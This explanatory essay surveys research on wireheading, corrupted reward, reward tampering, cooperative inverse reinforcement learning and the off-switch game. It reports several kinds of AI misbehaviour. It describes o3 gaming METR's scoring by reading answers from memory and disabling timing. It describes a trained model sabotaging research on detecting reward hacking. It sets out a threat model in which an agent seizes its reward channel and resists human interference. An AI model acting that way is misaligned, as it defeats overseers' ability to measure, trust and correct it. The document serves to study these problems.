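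More exploration would help. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike's prize-winning 2016 student paper was about this method, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it as a remedy for bad priors. But exploration also has risks. Leike and Hutter noted that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

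Leike also studied how several such agents interact. AIXI assumes that a program generates its percepts, but AIXI is not itself computable, so one AIXI cannot include another among its hypotheses. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. If each player starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other will actually use, they eventually settle into something close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains much by changing strategy. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to those strategies.

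*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a *reflective oracle* to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the ideal policies of agents that reason about the set. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could try to defeat it by asking which output is more likely and then producing the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. Ideal agents in an unfamiliar environment may still never learn to act well, but agents that use Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium.

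This let safety theorists study several ideal agents in the same world without assuming that one is much simpler than the others. It also gave agents a way to reason about themselves, which AIXI cannot do.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI interacts with its environment from outside, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their brain. A real AGI would run on hardware that it could damage or reprogram, which raises questions about self-modification and shutdown.

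The Canberra papers added the missing feature to the model. Everitt and colleagues gave the agent special actions that change its goal and assumed that it knew exactly what those actions did. Their theorem about realistic agents therefore applies only to agents that already have this knowledge. They recognised that a real agent would have to learn it, and suggested studying such learning as the next step.

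The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same method as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI*. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule.

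The proof relies on actions chosen to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, which weakens the result as evidence against joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment. They left open whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

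They were more enthusiastic about *reflective AIXI*, which MIRI researchers had built from reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include its own policy, so it can treat itself as part of the environment. A related design, Self-AIXI, learns to predict both its environment and its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which Wyeth and Hutter wrote with Leike and Taylor, uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 by treating the agent as just a collection of bits in the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubted that this was a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

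Reflective oracles also partly answer the objection that nobody can compute AIXI. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually get as close as anyone likes to the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have done so. The program might need longer than the age of the universe, so it is of no practical use to an engineer. Wyeth and Hutter still consider the result better than anything known for the original AIXI, and think it points towards a way of approximating an ideal agent.

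The objection matters more for some results than for others. The hedonistic chess agent needs only enough intelligence to find the bug and compare two totals, so a fairly modest machine could make the same mistake if its designers gave it that value function. Recursive self-improvement is much harder to study with these models, because a real machine might rewrite itself to make better use of limited memory and time, while reflective AIXI has no such limits. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat an opportunity to rewrite itself.

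## What did the Canberra group find about wireheading and corrupted reward?

Wireheading means getting a high reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the task. An agent whose goal is to receive reward can do this without changing its goal.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it wins 70% of its games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it could make its sensor always report 1, it would average 1 however it played. If an attempt to do this succeeds with probability p and otherwise loses the game, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than honest play when p is above 0.7. The reward therefore improves the chess of a program too weak to discover the sensor, but gives a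 program capable of discovering it a reason to stop playing.

Ring and Orseau had formalised the problem in 2011 in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave an agent modelled on AIXI a *delusion box*, which it can program to change its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It does this once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an agent that expects 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. Agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or try to predict their observations, also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids it, because it learns little from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. An entry on the forum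 LessWrong (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI with an earlier argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.

### Treating reward as evidence

To prevent wireheading, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 giving the agent a utility function that scores the state of the world, such as 1 for a won position on the board and −1 for a lost one. A false sensor reading would not change the position, so the agent would have no reason to produce one. This requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one would have much simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who shoots himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

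Everitt and Hutter were more concerned that somebody has to write the utility function. This is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers cannot read. They wanted to keep the convenience of reward without the incentive to cheat. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent tries to maximise a true utility function it does not know, and treats reward as evidence about it. In chess, for example, a judge looks at the state of the world and issues the reward that the true utility function gives to that state, but the agent sees only what its sensor reports.

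The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B predicts events. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in that state. The state includes the condition of the sensor, so B takes tampering into account.
- C is about utility. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. C(r | s) is the total probability of all the utility functions that give s a value of r, so it predicts what an honest judge would award.

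When the agent sees a reward r in state s, it discards every utility function that does not give s that value and rescales the rest. This gives its new belief, C(u | s, r). The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

summed over all states, rewards and utility functions.

This does not yet solve the problem. Every utility function that remains possible after the update has u(s) = r, so V(a) is the expected reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent has a reason to fake its evidence.

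Suppose the chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which scores a loss at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, only the perverse function fits what it observes, so it becomes certain that its designers wanted it to lose.

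| Action | Reward that B predicts | Reward that C predicts | Value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

Everitt and Hutter therefore allowed the agent to take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r in every state s the action might lead to. The third action fails this test, and the agent then prefers the neutral position to a loss.

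The general proof is short. Before acting, the agent can work out what it will believe about u on average afterwards, which is Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r), summed over the rewards. By Bayes' theorem, C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). For a permitted action, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel, so the average is just C(u). The agent cannot expect any permitted action to push its beliefs towards a convenient utility function. The value of a permitted action becomes

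V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change the person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

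### What the consistency assumption demands

The test is useful only if B and C agree whenever the sensor has not been tampered with, because otherwise the agent would also reject actions that leave the sensor alone. Everitt and Hutter call this the consistency assumption. It spares designers the difficult jobs of listing every way to tamper with a sensor and working out from the agent's internal state whether it has done so.

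The designers do need a prior C(u) that matches B. Everitt and Hutter suggested finding it from a few states in which the designers know the sensor is accurate, for example by running the agent under controlled conditions. In each such state s, the probabilities C(u) of all utility functions that assign it reward r must add up to B(r | s). This gives one equation for each level of reward, and the designers solve the equations for C(u).

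How closely the two sets of beliefs must match is an open question. A real system would learn B from data, so B would probably match C only roughly. An exact test might then forbid every action, while a more tolerant one could allow small deceptions. The theorem also covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

The test also does not catch all tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor fixed at 0 passes because the agent already expected a 0. Everitt and Hutter assumed that an agent would not tamper if it had nothing to gain, which is reasonable if tampering takes deliberate effort.

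Their small experiment checked the mathematics. Its 20 states combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent recovered C(u) accurately from two well-chosen honest states, and with most settings it was allowed to enter only honest states.

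### When reward can be wrong for any reason

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treated wireheading as one case of a wider problem, in which the observed reward differs from the true reward for any reason. In one of their examples, an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have, but lost every race. The score was a poor measure of racing, and the agent had not tampered with it. In another example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

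The Canberra group now shared this work with DeepMind. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* lists Everitt at ANU and Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg at DeepMind. A footnote adds Hutter as an author.

Their model, a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, has four parts:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
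- a true reward R(s) for each state, between 0 and 1;
- a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into an observed reward R̂(s).

The corruption function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and leaves the reward unchanged in uncorrupted states. The agent sees only the observed reward, R̂, but its designers care about the true reward, R. Everitt and colleagues measured failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than it would if it knew the environment and followed the best policy.

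Their first theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart and behaves identically in both, so any gain in true reward in one is an equal loss in the other.

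Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one environment only the shower gives true reward, and in the other only the cakes do. The robot can limit its worst-case loss by dividing its time equally, but it then loses half the available reward in either environment.

The first theorem is not surprising, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. The second is more troubling. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states were corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that good states were common. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can do as badly as one that maximises the observed reward. In the worst case, with n states that might be corrupt, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

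With 100 such states, that is 0.99. Suppose the agent has visited all of them and picks state 6 as the best. In another possible environment with the same observed rewards, just two of the 100 states are corrupt. State 6 has a true reward of only 0.01, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent settles in state 6 and never detects the error.

This is a worst case, and the agent may have had good reason to assign it a low probability. But an agent looking for high rewards will tend to find the states where the reward is too high, so it will encounter corruption more often than it would by chance. The result also shows how much the value-learning agent of 2016 depends on its consistency assumption, because treating reward as evidence is safe only if the agent has some independent way of checking when the reward is reliable.

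### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If corruption makes the observed reward too high, the agent never gets evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy was *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was a good idea.

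Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and in both the agent observes that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. The agent can trust these values, because they could be false only if both states were corrupt. In the ordinary setting, it would observe each state's reward only from that state. The second state's observed reward of 1 might then be false, or the first state's true reward might also be 1.

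More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can find the true rewards if it can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Information from a safe state is correct, and with more than 2q sources the majority must be correct. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the average regret of an agent seeking true reward falls to zero over time. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, so the convergence it guarantees is very slow. With 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to 10 steps, the proof gives a time limit of more than 10¹⁹ steps, though an agent that explores sensibly should need far fewer.

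Everitt and colleagues thought two existing proposals could meet this condition. One was to have the agent learn values from stories, which can describe almost any situation and which it can hear almost anywhere. The other was to have people carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory. They were less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley proposal in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. If the machine can watch a person only where it currently is, it may misread them wherever its sensors are faulty.

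The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. It works for a faulty camera in the shower, but not for a human evaluator who has the same mistaken opinion about showers wherever the agent is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that errors of human judgement probably needed different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good states

The second remedy needs no extra information. Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed *quantilisers*, agents that choose at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

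Suppose there are 100 states, one of them corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assumed that good states are common enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states to be on the list. With δ = 0.9, the list has at least 10 states. At worst, one is corrupt and worth 0, and the others are worth 0.9. The expected true reward is then at least 9/10 × 0.9 = 0.81, and since no policy can earn more than 1, the regret is at most 0.19.

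Other thresholds give weaker guarantees. With δ = 0.5, the list has at least 50 states, so the agent will probably avoid the corrupt one, but the rest may be worth only 0.5. The guarantee is therefore 49/50 × 0.5 = 0.49. With δ = 0.98, the list may have only two states, and the guarantee is again 1/2 × 0.98 = 0.49. In general, with q corrupt states out of n, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), and the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². For two corrupt states out of 100, this is about 0.26, compared with up to 0.99 for the two maximising agents.

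Random choice helps because a maximiser is likely to pick the corrupt state. But the agent has to choose randomly among good states. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes acts at random can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state if most actions lead there.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

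| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, a more random version of it | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning did very well by observed reward, averaging about 0.92 in all three cases. The quantilisers earned much more true reward with two or four goal tiles, but their results varied a lot between runs because a run that picked the corrupt tile earned almost none.

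The results with one goal tile are poor, and random choice does not fully explain them. With δ = 0.8, only the goal tile and the corrupt tile should have been on the list, and an even choice between them would have averaged about 0.45 instead of the observed 0.05. Perhaps the agent often failed to identify the goal tile. This grid also has far fewer good states than the theorem assumes, while the grid with four goal tiles has nearly enough.

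A larger practical problem is that the agent has to try every state before it chooses. This is harmless on a grid, but a powerful agent in the real world could not do it safely because some states would be disastrous. In most real tasks an agent also has to keep moving, so it would have to choose among whole policies instead of single states. Everitt and colleagues defined an agent that does this, but said it was unsuitable for practical use.

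### From corrupted reward to reward tampering

By 2019 Everitt and Hutter both had posts at DeepMind as well as ANU. With Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who had also joined DeepMind, they returned to the narrower problem of agents that interfere with their own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward and how to design one without that incentive. They left out agents like the racing boat, which exploit a bad scoring rule without changing it.

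They distinguished two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, much as rats in a 1954 experiment pressed a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centre until they forgot to eat and sleep. It can also feed the function false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to make it seem that it has arrived.

Everitt and colleagues studied these incentives by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent, however capable, can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it might be zero.

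In their main example, an agent on a grid is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
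| Goal-preserving | Judges the future by its present reward function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Change-ignoring | Judges the future by its present reward function and plans as if that function will keep control | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | Treats the correction as information about what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

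The goal-preserving agent is the realistic agent from the group's 2016 work on self-modification, and the change-ignoring agent plans much like the ignorant agent from that work. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the choice between the goal-preserving and change-ignoring agents depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

To deal with false information, the group developed Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that knows it has exploited a GPS bug does not believe it has arrived, so it gets no reward for arriving. The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be hard if they are the internal state of a neural network.

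Everitt and colleagues found that they could combine these designs so that neither kind of tampering would help the agent, under assumptions they considered reasonable. This result is more optimistic than the 2017 theorems, but the problem it addresses is easier. An agent with no reason to tamper may still do the wrong thing if its reward function is bad. They also left turning the designs into practical algorithms for later work.

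Hutter took a gloomier view in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They imagined a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. From past experience, the agent cannot tell whether its reward is the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward becomes 1, the agent has learned that it can get reward by controlling what the camera sees.

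Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would then try to secure its reward permanently by taking whatever resources that required and preventing people from interfering. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent is good at forming hypotheses and planning experiments, does not begin with a strong bias towards the first explanation, and can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it. They admitted that most of their assumptions were open to dispute. The most important one for present systems is that the agent plans to maximise its future reward at all.

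### Does this describe reward hacking in recent models?

Researchers now use *reward hacking* for any way of getting a high score that the designers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing mechanism. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, where the model could often see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten.

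The 2017 model describes these cases well, since the AI found a way to get a high score for work of little true value. The o3 example is also tampering in the narrow sense, because the code interfered with the measurement itself. The proposed remedy of checking a result from another source would have exposed the false timing, provided the AI could not reach the second test.

The theory's explanation of why an agent does this fits o3 less well. AIXI and the agents in the theorems choose actions by predicting future reward. A model usually receives no reward during evaluation, because its training is over, so o3 received none when it cheated on METR's tests. It may have been pursuing a high score as a goal, or repeating habits that had worked in training.

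In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we have no reason to assume trained systems seek reward. In most reinforcement learning, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action, which need not involve any thought of reward. A robot that earns reward for putting away dishes may end up caring about dishes, or may simply have good habits. If it never tampers with its reward during training, the algorithm doesn't strengthen that behaviour.

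Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper is compatible with Turner's argument because it defines a reinforcement-learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal. Its claims are therefore conditional on that definition, and it explicitly sets aside whether training produces a system with the intended goal. Turner's argument is a greater challenge to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, who predicted what advanced agents would probably do.

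An Anthropic experiment gives some support to both sides. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early so the tests appeared to pass. It also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, such as trying to sabotage research on detecting reward hacking. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

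The reward was the same in both versions, so it did not by itself determine what the model learned to pursue, much as Turner had argued. But his argument is reassuring about tampering only if a system never succeeds at tampering during training. Anthropic's model found ways to cheat, and the training algorithm reinforced them, whether or not the model was pursuing reward.

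## What did Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley propose instead of a fixed objective?

Hutter's group mostly took an agent's objective as given and asked what a very capable agent would do with it. Stuart Russell thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that the objective they gave a machine was correct. "It's the old King Midas problem," he told Conn (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and relatives turned to gold too.

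Russell did not think anyone knew how to write a better objective. When his centre opened, he said in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster". He wanted a machine whose only purpose is to give people what they want, and which starts out unsure what that is. The machine would treat a request as evidence about the person's wishes, so if King Midas had asked it to turn everything he touched to gold, it would have asked whether he meant everything.

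### From a grant to a centre

Russell's 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for a project on this idea. The project summary in *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes two difficulties. A machine that learns values from behaviour has to allow for human limitations, since people's failure to cure cancer so far does not mean they don't care about it. The machine is also limited, and must decide how long to think before it acts, which is the "metareasoning" of the title. According to the technical abstract, the core of the approach will be a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning, so Russell had the main idea at least a year before his centre existed.

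The papers' dates also show that the work came from an ordinary university group. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016) describes a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, with about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, which led to weekly group meetings. The group first posted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) on 9 June, almost three months before CHAI's launch. The off-switch paper came out in November, but its main theorems are already in Hadfield-Menell's undated slides, *The Off Switch*, which MIRI hosts and which he probably made for its colloquium that June. Both papers' acknowledgements mention CHAI, but this is misleading for the first paper, because the current version is a 2024 revision.

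Russell would not have announced a centre without a large new grant. According to Open Philanthropy, besides his FLI grant he had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, most of it already committed. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Its staff hoped a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning and an easier subject to build a career on. They gave the centre a 50% chance of both spending at least $2 million a year and having a reasonably good reputation within two years.

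### Learning a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng, later one of the sceptics about AI risk. In the probabilistic version, θ stands for the unknown details of a person's reward function, and the learner applies Bayes' theorem:

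P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) P(θ).

If someone walks past the biscuits every morning to make coffee, values of θ that favour coffee become more probable. The behaviour never identifies a single θ, because many reward functions fit it, including one that gives zero reward for everything and so fits any behaviour.

The method also assumes that the person acts as she would if no one were observing her. If she knows that a robot is learning from her, she may get better results by behaving differently.

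### A game in which only the human knows the reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, worked with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell to turn the problem into a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws θ from a known distribution, and only the human sees it. Both players see the state of the world and what the other does. They receive the same reward, and both try to maximise

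E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The robot does not adopt the human's tastes as its own. It gains when she gets her coffee and has no use for coffee itself.

Games between players with different information are usually very hard to solve, because the best move may depend on everything each player has seen. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that this game has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state, the robot's current belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself. The proof reduces the game to a problem with one decision-maker, a coordinator who instructs both players but cannot see θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible value of θ. The coordinator's problem is a *partially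 observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent plans without seeing the whole state, and researchers already had methods for solving it.

The reduction takes a lot of computation. With four possible human actions and ten possible reward functions, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ (more than a million) rules to choose from at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. It also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

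A more basic difficulty is that nobody can program the human. The 2016 paper acknowledges that a coordinator for both players is "clearly infeasible in reality" and leaves to future work how a person and a robot would arrive at compatible policies by themselves.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In the paper's small example, a paper clip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two staples, two paper clips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paper clips or 50 of each.

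Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. A robot that assumes she is an expert expects her to make whatever is worth most to her at the time, so it expects her to make one of each only if she values them equally.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
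| Two paper clips | 0.98 | 90 paper clips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice is two staples, which is worth 0.02 more than one of each. But a robot that assumes it is watching an expert would infer that she cares much more about staples than about paper clips, which leads to an outcome worth about four less to her. She therefore does better to depart from the expert's choice and make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

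Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested the idea in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random place and tried to collect reward alone. The reward depended on either three or ten features of the grid, and the researchers tried 500 random reward functions for each combination of grid and teaching method. A human acting as an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one acting as a teacher also visited other good areas to show the robot what mattered. Robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately than those that learned from the expert, and the advantage was highly statistically significant with both three and ten features.

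This is good evidence for the mathematics but weak evidence about people, because the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned and could calculate what to show it. The paper predicts that experienced users will also teach this way, which is plausible but would need testing with real users. A follow-up experiment found that the teacher did best when the robot expected it to be somewhat less than perfectly rational. A robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection it cannot distinguish between reward functions that have the same best route.

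### The off-switch game

Russell's standard answer to sceptics who say that people could just turn a dangerous system off was that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stop people turning it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a robot that would not disable its off switch but would still be useful. A robot that turns itself off at once is safe, but it does no work.

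The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what the action it is considering is worth to her. It moves first and can act immediately, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, for a value of 0, or defer, by announcing the action and waiting while the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

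- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot therefore defers, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, so the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

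The result depends on the robot treating the human's use of the switch as information. If the robot thinks she presses it at random, it expects her to stop good and bad actions equally often. If she presses the switch half the time, deferring is worth 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 from acting. When the presses are random, the value of deferring lies between the values of acting and switching off, so it can't be better than both. MIRI researchers had run into a similar problem in 2015, when the best they could do was make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

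### When the human makes mistakes

A real person sometimes presses the switch at the wrong time. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring in the example is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

This beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring is worth 0.95 − e, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. In general, for this kind of action, a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

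Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 1, she makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when the stakes are 1 and about 5% of the time when they are 3. If the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

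Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(u) is how fast the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her choices depend closely on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

Δ, the robot's incentive to let a human switch it off, should sometimes be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

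Making every robot extremely uncertain about what people want, so that it always defers, would leave it unable to choose a sensible action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for complicated systems, which have many options.

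### What the critics found

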